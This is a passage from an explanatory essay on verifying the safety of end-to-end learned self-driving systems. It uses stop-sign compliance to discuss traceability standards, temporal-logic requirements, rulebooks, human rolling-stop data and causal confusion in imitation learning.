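# Whether end-to-end learned driving can be verified as safe

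## How a car can stop at a stop sign without being told to

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, accelerate and brake a car in place of a person. For most of the field's history, engineers built these systems from separate parts and wrote much of the driving behaviour as program code. Several companies have since replaced some or nearly all of that code with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights learned from examples. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift from modular, rule-based pipelines to large models that can turn raw sensor input directly into driving actions.

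The older design, called a modular stack, has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, with defined interfaces between them. In end-to-end learned driving, one jointly trained network maps sensor data to a planned path or to the controls, with no hand-written driving rules in between. Its policy is the function it has learned from what the car senses to what the car does next. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a simple network took input from a camera and a laser range finder and produced steering. The approach is now used on a much larger scale. In the keynote *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, said that 1.3 million vehicles receive the company's self-driving software.

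A stop sign shows why an end-to-end system is hard to check. Drivers must stop completely at the line, give way, and then go. In a modular stack, a programmer has written this one-sentence rule into the code, but an end-to-end system can stop the car without anyone having done so.

### The stop as a written rule

A car with a modular stack approaches the sign at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second). A detector, now usually a neural network itself, searches the camera images and reports a stop sign at a certain position with a certain confidence. If the car carries a detailed map, the software can check whether the map also shows a sign at this junction and where the painted line is. A prediction module estimates what other road users will do. The planner then applies the rule that if a stop sign governs the lane, the car must stop at the line and may move off only once it has stopped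 and the junction is clear. Braking distance at constant deceleration is v²/2a, so at a gentle 2 metres per second squared the car has to start braking about 45 metres before the line. The control module operates the brakes to follow that speed profile.

Chen and colleagues say this design is easier to interpret and debug. If the car runs the sign, an engineer can check the log interface by interface to find out whether the detector missed the sign, the map lacked it or the planner put the stop line in the wrong place. Even in this design, programmers specify only part of the stopping behavior. No programmer described the pixels of a faded or half-hidden stop sign, which the detector learned to recognize from examples.

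The modular design also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers tune the parts for different targets, such as a detector for its score at finding objects in images and a planner for safety and comfort. Errors can also build up as each part passes its output to the next. Elluswamy adds that much of driving is hard to write down at all. One of his examples is choosing between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. In another, the car should wait for a flock of chickens that wants to cross the road but can drive around geese that are just sitting there, so a modular stack would need a data field for the birds' intent.

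### The stop as a learned habit

An end-to-end network has no line of code that tells the car to stop at a stop sign. Many such networks output a path as a series of points the car should reach at fixed time intervals. To stop the car, the network outputs points that get closer together and then coincide just before the stop line. Whether it does so depends on its weights, which depend on its training.

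Most of that training is imitation learning, in which the network learns to match recorded driving by an expert, usually a human. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses pairs (s, a), where s is the sensor data and a is the driver's action. Training searches for weights θ that minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a), where π_θ is the policy and ℓ measures how far its output is from the driver's action. If the recordings contain thousands of approaches to stop signs, a network that keeps its speed where the drivers braked has a large error on all of them, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network outputs a path that slows down when a red octagon appears by the roadside. Nobody had to label the sign, and nothing in the formula requires the network to use it rather than some other cue that tends to accompany braking. A second form of imitation learns a scoring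 function that ranks the human's path highest, and the car then picks the highest-scoring of many candidate paths.

Developers sometimes follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nearly all of this happens in simulation, because the policy has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. In the August 2024 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end system trained by reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation, though they noted that the method was used to refine networks already trained by imitation. Companies now describe reinforcement learning as routine. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which the driving network practises in a simulator and is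 rewarded or penalised for its actions, with help from a separate model, the Critic, that evaluates driving.

Reinforcement learning brings back a written rule, but only during training. An engineer can write a penalty for crossing the line at more than zero speed, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce that penalty. The car runs on the resulting weights and not on the rule itself, so a full stop is more likely but not guaranteed.

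The size of the mapping helps explain why nobody can read the rule off those weights. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces a post in which Elluswamy estimates the size of the network's input. Seven cameras at 36 frames per second and 5 million pixels per frame, with 30 seconds of history cut into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, produce about 1.5 billion patches. Maps, motion data and sound bring the total to roughly 2 billion inputs. The network reduces these to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy said in his 2026 keynote that the figures were an illustration and not Tesla's exact configuration.

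### Tesla's 2023 demonstration

The claim that a car doesn't need a stop-sign rule reached a wide audience in August 2023, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S. The car was running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driving software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's statement that version 11 had contained over 300,000 lines of C++, a programming language, and that version 12 had "basically none of that". According to Musk, no line of code told the car to slow for speed bumps, leave room for cyclists or stop at a stop sign, and it had learned from video recorded by Tesla customers' cars. The figure of 300,000 lines rests on Musk's word and refers to the explicit control code, not all the software in the car.

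On the same drive, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted marking without halting. Elluswamy's explanation was that only 0.5 percent of people in the data Tesla had analysed actually stop at stop signs. Kothari gives no sample size or definition of a stop for that number, so it is best taken as a rough indication. If it is anywhere near right, a network that copied those drivers perfectly would make a full stop at about one in 200 signs. The rolling stop would then be an accurate imitation of illegal human driving rather than a malfunction.

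Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. Kothari does not report how, but with no rule to edit, the obvious ways are to choose recordings in which drivers stop fully or to penalize incomplete stops more heavily in training. The correction had not fully worked that day. Later in the drive, the car nearly ran a red light and Musk intervened. This was a single drive with unreleased software three years ago, so it is little evidence of how often a current Tesla makes a full stop. It does show that learning from human driving does not ensure that a car obeys stop signs, and that the developer has to do extra work to make it obey them.

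### What "end-to-end" covers

Musk's description suggests an opaque system that takes in camera images and works the pedals. Some systems have looked like that, but the term "end-to-end" now covers many others. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call it "increasingly overloaded". In its narrowest sense it means a network that goes straight from camera image to steering angle, but many influential recent designs keep recognisable structure inside. UniAD, a research system that the paper treats as a turning point, detects and tracks objects, maps the road and predicts traffic, with all of these tasks organised around the final plan. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports the view of Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that the phrase describes a way of training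 and not an architecture, so a system can have modules and still be trained as a whole.

Two differences between systems matter more than the "end-to-end" label to anyone who has to check the stop: whether the network outputs anything besides the path, such as a list of detected objects, that an engineer can compare with the real street, and whether a written rule outside the network can override it. The five companies below differ on both. Nearly everything known about their designs comes from the companies, which are selling them.

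**Tesla** is closest to the single-network design. Elluswamy describes a network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation, and the car's motion and sound, and produces the next action. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him saying that during training, corrections flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The same network can also output detected vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in ordinary language, which engineers use to trace a wrong action back to something the network failed to recognize. An output that marks the stop sign is evidence that the network detected it, but doesn't by itself show that the car braked because of it. Elluswamy's 2025 post doesn't mention a separate checker with written rules, so it is unclear whether the cars have one.

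**Wayve**, a London company that licenses its system to carmakers, also presents its design as a single network. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with a summary of the design as sensors in, motion out and a very large network in the middle, but called this the simple version. He was sceptical of joining a rules-based stack to a learned one, which he thought often gets "the worst of both worlds". Yet Reuters reported in July 2026, in a story carried by TimesLIVE, that Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the unfolding traffic and uses it to identify safe paths. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in one of Wayve's own diagrams but could not discover how it works. Wayve has not made clear how much of that part is learned or whether it can overrule the rest of the system.

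**Waymo** trains its network end to end and has it output objects, their attributes and the layout of the road as well as paths. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a hard backstop, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company considers this layer necessary because even the best models "still hallucinate", as its head of onboard software warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo calls the layer "AI-based", while the Reuters report describes it as a rules-based approach built from software code and maps. It is presumably some of each, but Waymo has not published the proportions or said whether the laws the layer enforces include a full stop at stop signs.

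The chipmaker Nvidia sells carmakers a system with two stacks that run in parallel. In its announcement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia says an end-to-end stack handles the core driving, while a classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. Nvidia's product page describes the classical stack as safety-certified perception and planning, but does not explain which stack prevails when one would stop and the other would not.

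**Mobileye**, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, keeps the most structure. Its post *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system that divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, with dedicated models for each. The system also includes a written safety model called RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), whose principles, Mobileye says, "don't need to be learned". Mobileye uses end-to-end learning within this system, but the post does not specify how much of the planning comes from it. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive announced another layer in January 2026, for slower reasoning about context, separate from the fast decisions on which safety depends.

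Understanding AI suggests that the differences are probably smaller than any of these companies likes to admit. That seems right about training, where Tesla, Wayve and Waymo have converged. It is less persuasive about checking, because an assessor has something to read only if the car has an independent written check on its path.

### The vocabulary of checking

A *requirement* is a written statement of what the system must do, such as come to a standstill before the line at a stop sign. *Verification* means checking that the system meets its requirements. *Validation* means checking that a system that meets them is safe and fit for use in the real world. A car could halt at every stop sign and so pass verification, but fail validation because it brakes so late and hard that other drivers run into it. It might also fail validation because the requirement covers signs on posts but omits signs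 held by road workers.

Both checks apply within an *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends the system to drive. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The importance of that argument depends on whether a person is supervising the car. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or supervised driving, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches, can intervene and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system drives within its stated conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system is still limited to its ODD, but it must reach a safe state without help if something goes wrong. Level 5 has no limits on where or when the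 system can drive. A company may work at more than one level. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian pension fund, says that cars with Wayve's system will go on sale from 2027 with "L2+" (a trade label for hands-off driving under supervision), and that Wayve is also aiming at Levels 3 and 4. Wayve's first rides through Uber in London carry a trained driver, IoT Insider reports. Tesla sells a supervised system and, according to Elluswamy, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in Austin, Houston and Dallas. If a supervised car starts to roll through a stop sign, the person watching may be able to brake, whereas a car with nobody at the wheel relies entirely on the policy and any checks around it.

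In a modular stack, an assessor can begin to verify the stop by reading the planner's code to check that it requires zero speed at the line. Testing can then concentrate on whether the detector and the map give that rule the correct inputs. With an end-to-end network, the assessor has no such rule to read. Kendall thinks it naive to expect to trace a complex intelligent machine's behavior to "a single line of code" that caused it. If he is right, what could replace reading the rule?

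## Whether a rule must be in the code before it can be checked

A sceptic would answer that nothing can replace it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers verify a system by tracing each requirement to the part that implements it and checking that part.
2. A trained driving network has no part that implements "stop at stop signs".
3. Therefore nobody can verify that the network meets that requirement.

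The argument's assumption about networks is close to true. An engineer may find weights that matter for the stop, but nobody put them there for that purpose, and the same weights help with the rest of the driving. The weak point is the assumption that verification needs a traceable part. That assumption comes from how the car industry develops safety-critical software.

### Tracing a requirement to a part

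Engineers often draw a development project as a letter V. They work down the left arm, dividing a requirement for the whole car into requirements for its systems and then for pieces of software, until a programmer can write code at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, testing the code, the systems and finally the car, each against the requirement at the same height on the left. Suppose the car must stop before the line at a stop sign. Gentle braking from 30 miles per hour takes about 45 metres, so the engineers might require the perception system to report the sign at 60 metres, which leaves the planner about one second to react. The planner must then set a target speed of zero at the line, and a programmer writes the function that does this. Testing starts with this function and ends with the car at a real junction.

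Traceability is the record of these links, which lets an assessor trace a requirement to its function or a function back to the reason it exists. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires such a record. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, explains that the standard also matches the effort to the danger through automotive safety integrity levels. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often cars are in the situation and how well someone could still avert the harm. The levels run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous practices. The hazard of a car running a stop sign with nobody at the wheel would probably be rated D.

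This practice is hard to apply when the part at the bottom of the V is a neural network. Borg, Englund and Durán (2017) point out in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* that manufacturers must show that the delivered car satisfies every safety requirement. With deep learning, some of the traces end in a network. Code coverage, the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have run, illustrates the problem. High coverage of a hand-written planner means that the tests have reached its rarely used branches. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every camera frame, so testing it on a single frame covers nearly all of its code but provides almost no evidence that it is safe.

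*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) attributes the conflict to the standard, which was not designed for machine learning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviews every requirement in the software part of the standard and proposes new ones to fill the gaps. *Safely Entering the Deep* says that some existing requirements clearly cannot apply to learned software. These assessments are eight or nine years old, and later documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 address learned or autonomous systems directly.

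*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes tracing a requirement to the training data instead of the code. Developers would refine the requirement into a "domain coverage model" that they can link to the training set. For the requirement to stop at stop signs, this model might list signs at night, in snow, faded or half hidden by a branch, with the recordings that cover each. A reviewer whose comments appear in the paper's appendix rightly objected that this gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil the requirement. Tesla's recordings no doubt included many stop signs, and the network still learned to roll through them.

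The industry already accepts that a hazard can arise without a faulty part. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. If a detector works as its developers built it but misses a sign against a low sun, nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Developers who apply it look for weaknesses in the intended function and for conditions that trigger them, such as the low sun. They reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of their evidence comes from how the system behaves across scenarios. Manufacturers apply this standard alongside ISO 26262 and still trace requirements, but they no longer treat a correct trace as sufficient, even for a modular stack.

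### Checking the stop from outside

The requirement concerns what the car does at the line, so anyone with a surveyed stop line and a log of the car's position and speed can check whether it stopped, however its software is arranged. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, defines the desired behaviour by actions and outcomes that an observer can measure, leaving out the car's internal states. The test at the top right of the V works the same way, as does a human driving test. However, a driving examiner can rely on long experience of how people who drive well for half an hour drive afterwards, and nobody has comparable experience with a new network.

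The sceptic can fairly reply that outside checks only sample behaviour. A thousand full stops at dry junctions in daylight don't establish what the car will do on a wet road at dusk. Someone who reads the planner's code can conclude that the target speed at the line is zero in every case where the software marks a stop sign as governing the lane. They can do this because the planner works with a small set of inputs that people defined. Nobody can reason in the same way about every possible sequence of camera frames. How many observed stops would be enough is a statistical question, and no finite number covers every case.

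Without a written stop-sign rule, engineers lose a real check, but a less powerful one than the sceptic suggests. Reading the planner's code can show only that the car will stop if the detector or the map reports the sign, and the detector is itself a learned network that engineers can only test on a sample of cases. Suppose the planner's code is perfect, but the car has no map and its detector finds the sign in time on 999 of every 1,000 approaches. The car will run about one stop sign in 1,000, the same as an end-to-end car that stops on 999 of every 1,000 approaches.

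The coded rule does make the cause of a failure easier to find. An assessor of the modular car knows that the remaining failures come from perception, the map or the brakes, and can test the detector separately on millions of stored images. In an end-to-end network, the fault may lie anywhere between the pixels and the path, and retraining may move it. The sceptic is right that nobody can verify the learned stop by inspection, but engineers can still check it by observation, with more left uncertain than in a modular stack.

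### Writing the stop as a formula

A rule checked from outside the system must be more exact than "stops at stop signs". It has to specify how slow counts as stopped, how long the car must stay stopped and how close to the line it must be. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a post on an Arizona cycling-law blog, quotes a definition from the state's code, "complete cessation from movement". But a measured speed is rarely exactly zero, and the definition gives no duration.

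Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms for time. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) uses three of these terms, "always", "eventually" and "until", for requirements such as always staying in lane or eventually leaving the intersection. The simplest version, linear temporal logic, deals only with the order of events. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and clock time, both of which are needed to specify the stop.

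Let v be the car's speed in metres per second and d the distance in metres from its front bumper to the line, positive before the line and negative beyond it. A possible requirement is:

(d ≥ 0) until always[0, 1 s] (0 ≤ d ≤ 2 and v < 0.1)

In words, the car must not cross the line until it has spent a full second behind it, within 2 metres of it, moving at less than 0.1 metres per second. Without the 2-metre limit, a car could halt 50 metres back in a queue and later roll straight over the line. These numbers are choices, and a stricter engineer could require two seconds. At just under 0.1 metres per second, a car can creep almost 10 centimetres during its one-second "stop".

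Every recorded drive either satisfies or breaks a formula like this. The drive also gets a robustness score, which is positive if it satisfies the formula, negative if it breaks it, and further from zero the larger the margin. The score for v < 0.1 is 0.1 − v. For "A and B", it is the lower of the two scores, and for "always", it is the lowest score during the period. For "A until B", a program tries every moment at which B could begin. For each moment, it takes the lower of B's score and the lowest score of A up to then, and it keeps the highest result.

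A car might brake to 0.8 metres per second, hold that speed for one second while it moves from 1.2 to 0.4 metres before the line, and then accelerate across. Its distances meet the requirement throughout that second, so their scores are positive, but its speed scores 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The car never goes slower than 0.8 metres per second, so no other second of the approach scores higher, and the drive as a whole scores −0.7. A car that ignored the sign and held 13.4 metres per second would score −13.3.

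A tester can therefore rank a thousand failed stops instead of just counting them, and can see scores worsen after a software update before any drive fails. But the best possible score is 0.1, because speed cannot fall below zero, so an error of 0.05 metres per second in the speed measurement matters a great deal for a pass and very little for a bad failure. The score also mixes units. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, has a protocol for observing drivers that counts a full stop over the line as partial compliance and slowing without stopping as none. Under the formula, a car that stops half a metre over the line scores −0.5 and the rolling car −0.7. This order matches the agency's only by coincidence, because the first number is in metres and the second in metres per second. Engineers have to rescale the numbers before comparing them.

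### What the formula leaves open

Researchers have spent years translating traffic law into logic of this kind. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates the work into codification, which turns the words of the law into a logical formula, and concretisation, which gives each term in the formula a precise interpretation.

It is easy to make mistakes even when translating a rule into formal logic. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap before moving off. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) paraphrases the rule to prepare it for temporal logic: when there is a stop sign, the vehicle should always stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. A literal translation might be "always, if there is a stop sign, then stopped until safe gap". But in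 standard temporal logic, "A until B" is already true if B is true at the start. A car that arrives at an empty junction, where there is already a safe gap, could therefore satisfy the formula without stopping, although the Highway Code still requires it to stop. Writing the stop and the wait as separate requirements fixes this.

The term "safe gap" needs a concrete definition. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) describes the road from car A onward as three consecutive stretches: the space reserved for A, free space before the junction, and a gap on the junction large enough for A. An engineer still has to decide how large that gap must be when traffic is approaching at 50 miles per hour.

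To check a rule such as "if there is a stop sign, the car must stop", a tester has to decide what "there is a stop sign" means. If it refers to the junction as the road authority laid it out, a car can fail for missing a sign that no camera could show, because a branch hides it or a storm has knocked it down. If it refers to what the car's own software detected, a car that misses every sign never breaks the rule, because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A sensible requirement would probably refer to signs that an attentive driver could see, and someone would have to identify those signs without relying on the car's software.

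A stop sign printed on the back of a lorry raises the opposite problem. It is red, octagonal and fully visible, but the car should not stop for it. The rule must apply only to signs that govern the car's lane, which depends on who put the sign there and why. Shape alone can't determine this, because a lorry may be carrying a real sign to a building site, and a road worker may hold up a portable one that drivers must obey.

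A police officer who waves traffic through overrides the sign. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts exceptions into the assumption of a rule, so the assumption here would become "if a sign governs the lane and no officer is directing the car onward". This adds only a few words to the formula, but someone now has to define an officer, distinguish the officer's gesture from a pedestrian's wave, and work out which car it is meant for.

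When two cars arrive together at a junction with a stop sign on every approach, both can satisfy the stopping requirement, but it does not determine which goes first. American drivers usually give way to the car on their right. If four cars arrive at once, each has a car on its right, so if they all followed the rule literally, none would ever move. A car that never moves again also satisfies the stopping formula, so the specification must also require the car to cross eventually. Too much caution is also a problem in practice. *Cars that learn from humans*, a forum transcription of a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, describes a drive in April 2023 during which Musk tapped the accelerator because he thought the car was too deferential at a four-way stop.

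Hand-written code has these gaps too. A programmer who writes "if a stop sign governs the lane, stop at the line" relies on the same undefined words. If the branch hides the sign, the planner never applies the rule, and the car drives through the junction without stopping, even though an assessor has read and approved the code. A map can help when a sign has fallen, but an end-to-end network can also take a map as input. Code can also implement the wrong rule correctly, as with the rolling-stop feature that Tesla recalled in 2022. Writing the rule in code does give the programmer a known place to add the exception for the officer.

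### Ranking rules that conflict

Adding every exception to every formula soon becomes unmanageable, so Censi and colleagues propose ranking the rules instead, in a "rulebook". Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, meaning the movements of the car and of everyone around it, and returns a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers are worse. Censi and colleagues prefer scores that increase with the extent of the violation. For example, a speed-limit rule might count the time spent over the limit, so that a car that has to break the rule breaks it as little as possible.

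Under the ranking, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Suppose a lorry with failing brakes is coming up behind the car at a stop sign and the junction ahead is clear. If the car stops, its violation of the stopping rule is zero, but the lorry hits it. If it crosses the line at 3 metres per second, its violation is 2.9 and nobody is hurt. Crossing is better if "avoid collisions" ranks above "stop at the line". A rule to obey police officers can also rank above the stopping rule, and a rule to make progress can rank below it.

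Developers need not rank every pair of rules. In one of the paper's examples, a car meets an obstacle, and the rulebook doesn't rank keeping clear of it against staying in lane, so the car may either squeeze past or cross the lane boundary. Developers can settle such questions later, for instance by adding national rules to an international base. The paper proves that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others.

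The last of these causes a problem with stop signs. If the developers forgot the police officer, they can't add the missing rule at the bottom, because it has to outrank the sign. Adding it higher up may reverse preferences they have already checked, so they would have to check again. Strict ranking also allows no trade-offs between rules. If the top rule minimises the energy of a collision with a person, the slightest reduction in that energy justifies any violation of all the rules below it. The paper leaves such choices to people, ideally through national regulation after public debate, and says that its examples are not nuTonomy's actual specification.

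A rulebook is useful for assessing end-to-end driving because it scores outcomes. nuTonomy's cars used rulebooks to choose between paths, but the paper treats the planner as a black box. An assessor could therefore apply the same rules to recorded drives by a network that contains none of them. The assessor would still have to define what counts as a governing sign or an officer.

### Human driving as the specification

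Human drivers often roll through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. Requiring the car to do what human drivers do, which is roughly the idea behind imitation learning, is therefore a poor way to avoid all this at a stop sign.

How far they disagree depends on which figure one accepts. Kothari reported that Elluswamy gave a figure of 0.5 percent at the August 2023 demonstration. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* adds that Musk first said about 5 percent and his companion corrected him.

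Field studies mostly find more full stops than that. Johannes Feest watched drivers in California for *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), choosing stop signs partly because their language is "simply and unambiguously" a command to stop. According to the summary in *Stop Sign Compliance*, about 15 percent of his drivers stopped fully when there was no cross traffic, while 58 percent rolled through at 2 to 10 miles per hour. The same post lists other studies that found voluntary full stop rates of 24.1, 4.6 and 1 percent. The lowest rate comes from four residential junctions where the observer thought the signs were there to slow traffic rather than because the junctions needed them. The highest comes from a study that counted a stop only if the car stood still for two seconds. The studies' definitions and locations differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

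More recently, the Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024) used instrumented cars at rural junctions in six American states. In a sample of 111 ordinary approaches to stop signs, about 25 percent of drivers stopped fully, 44 percent braked but kept rolling at under 5 miles per hour, and 32 percent never got that slow. If the true rate were 0.5 percent, we would expect less than one full stop in a sample of that size, but this one contained about 28. The sample is small and comes from junctions where the researchers had also recorded a crash or a near miss, so it may not represent American roads in general. A larger set of 1,073 approaches to two-way stops doesn't separate full from rolling stops, but the average lowest speed near the junction was 1.32 metres per second. Against the 0.1 threshold, that speed scores −1.22, which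 is worse than the rolling car in the worked example.

Tesla's number may be the share of drivers who always stop fully, rather than the share of stops that are full. Notebookcheck reports that 0.5 percent of drivers come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs. If every driver stopped fully at a quarter of signs, at random, only about 0.4 percent would have a perfect record after four signs. Tesla has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can tell which reading is right. The weaker claim, that most drivers don't fully stop when the road looks clear, has good support.

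Drivers behave as if a stop sign meant "give way". In the Federal Highway Administration's data on two-way stops, the odds that a driver made at least a rolling stop were about 2.2 times as high when a vehicle was on the main road. This behaviour is close to the faulty reading of Rule 171, under which a driver needs to stop only if there is no safe gap.

The danger of that habit is less clear than the law suggests. *Live Stop-Controlled Intersection Data Collection* (Doerzaph, Neale and colleagues, 2007) cites a review of police reports on 1,788 crashes at stop signs. In about two-thirds of them, the driver had reportedly stopped and then pulled out, most often because he or she had not seen the other vehicle. Drivers have a reason to claim that they stopped, so the true share may be lower. Still, a car could pass every check on stopping and be unsafe because it misjudges gaps in traffic.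 The Federal Highway Administration found that the odds of not stopping were 1.65 times as high before a crash or near miss as on ordinary approaches. But there were only 19 such events, and the range of uncertainty, from 0.61 to 4.47, includes no difference. A regulator might decide to allow the habit. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, mentioned a federal study of whether self-driving cars should be free to imitate humans who creep at stop signs.

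According to *Cars that learn from humans*, human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded videos from customers' cars, and Tesla trained the network only on situations that the driver had handled well. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Isaacson does not mention a filter for full stops in this passage, though one would fit Musk's remark that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the stop sign. Such a filter would take a lot of labelling if the 0.5 percent figure were a rate per approach, since labellers would discard 199 clips for every one they kept.

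Filtering the clips to keep only full stops still takes a written requirement, because someone has to decide how slow a car must be, and for how long, to count as stopped. The formula requires the same decision. Filtering also skews the sample. Many drivers stop fully only because another car is coming, so the remaining clips will contain too many junctions with cross traffic, and a network trained on them might learn to stop for the traffic rather than the sign.

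## Whether the car stops for the right reason

A network that has learned to stop for cross traffic instead of the stop sign passes every stopping test at a busy junction. The car halts at the line, the formula gives a good score, and the log of positions and speeds doesn't show why the car stopped. The fault appears only when the road is empty and the car drives past the sign without stopping.

A car ahead can cause the same problem in training. City drivers often reach a stop sign behind another car, so brake lights ahead predict the driver's own braking well. A network that relies on those lights will stop at many signs, but will then follow the leading car across the line. The network has no planner code to read, so the assessor has to work out what triggers the stop from the car's behaviour or from the network's internals.

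### Cues that predict braking but don't cause it

The car's own recent motion is an especially strong cue. Gentle braking from 30 miles per hour takes 6.7 seconds, or 67 decisions at ten per second. The human driver begins to brake at one of these and keeps braking through the other 66. A network that repeats the previous action therefore matches the driver on 66 decisions, or 98.5 percent, without using the sign. When that network drives the car, it never begins to brake, because it has no earlier braking to repeat.

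*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driving closely, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. That works in the recordings because the human had already pressed the brake, which turned the light on. On the road, the light depends on the network's own braking, so it stays off and the car keeps going. This is called causal confusion, where a network relies on something that goes along with the expert's action but doesn't cause it. A typical symptom is that giving the network more information makes it drive worse.

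Their experiments reproduced the effect in simulations of two standard control problems and three Atari games. In one condition, the network also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the previous action in the control problems, and the game screens were left unchanged. The networks had identical designs and learned from the same demonstrations, and all of them predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

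The paper's driving evidence comes from an earlier study in which other researchers trained networks in the video game GTA V with and without a history of the car's positions. The network with the history was better at predicting held-out human driving. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance of the network without it (145 against 269 in the study's units) and collided nearly twice as often (6.5 against 3.4). These results suggest causal confusion but don't prove it, because the collision counts varied a lot between runs and nobody traced the failures to a particular cue. De Haan and colleagues add that a later study by Codevilla and others confirmed the problem in realistic driving.

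Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs masked, then let it act under different masks and keep the mask that earned the most reward. This found the true causes in the two control problems within tens of trials. But the method needs inputs that are already separated into meaningful factors. It also needs the policy to act, or an expert to answer questions about new situations, because recordings alone cannot in general show which cue is the cause.

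Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) repeated the previous-action test and found that all the standard imitation methods it compared failed, including one that practises in the environment. A method that also plans ahead when choosing an action did much better. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recordings and poor performance in use. Reinforcement learning should help, because a policy that never starts braking is penalised in the simulator. But the reward can have the same fault if developers train it on human judgements instead of writing it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study of three robot tasks in which learned rewards picked up the wrong cues even with large numbers of human preferences.

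*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several countermeasures for driving. ChauffeurNet, an imitation-trained planner, had its past motion randomly hidden during training so that it could not depend on that information. RAD used reinforcement learning in a reconstructed 3D scene. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that is meant to cancel out the influence of context, and reports more robust planning on deliberately biased data. These methods reduce reliance on the cues their developers thought of, but an assessor would still have to check for others.

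### How one mistake leads to more

Even a network that uses the right cues makes occasional errors, and a small error can take the car into situations that its training data did not cover. Suppose the car starts braking for the sign two seconds late. At 13.4 metres per second, it has covered 27 of the 45 metres it had to stop in, and it has to brake at about 5 metres per second squared instead of 2. Careful drivers seldom brake that late, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Keeping only clips of good driving, as Tesla's labellers did, makes such examples even rarer.

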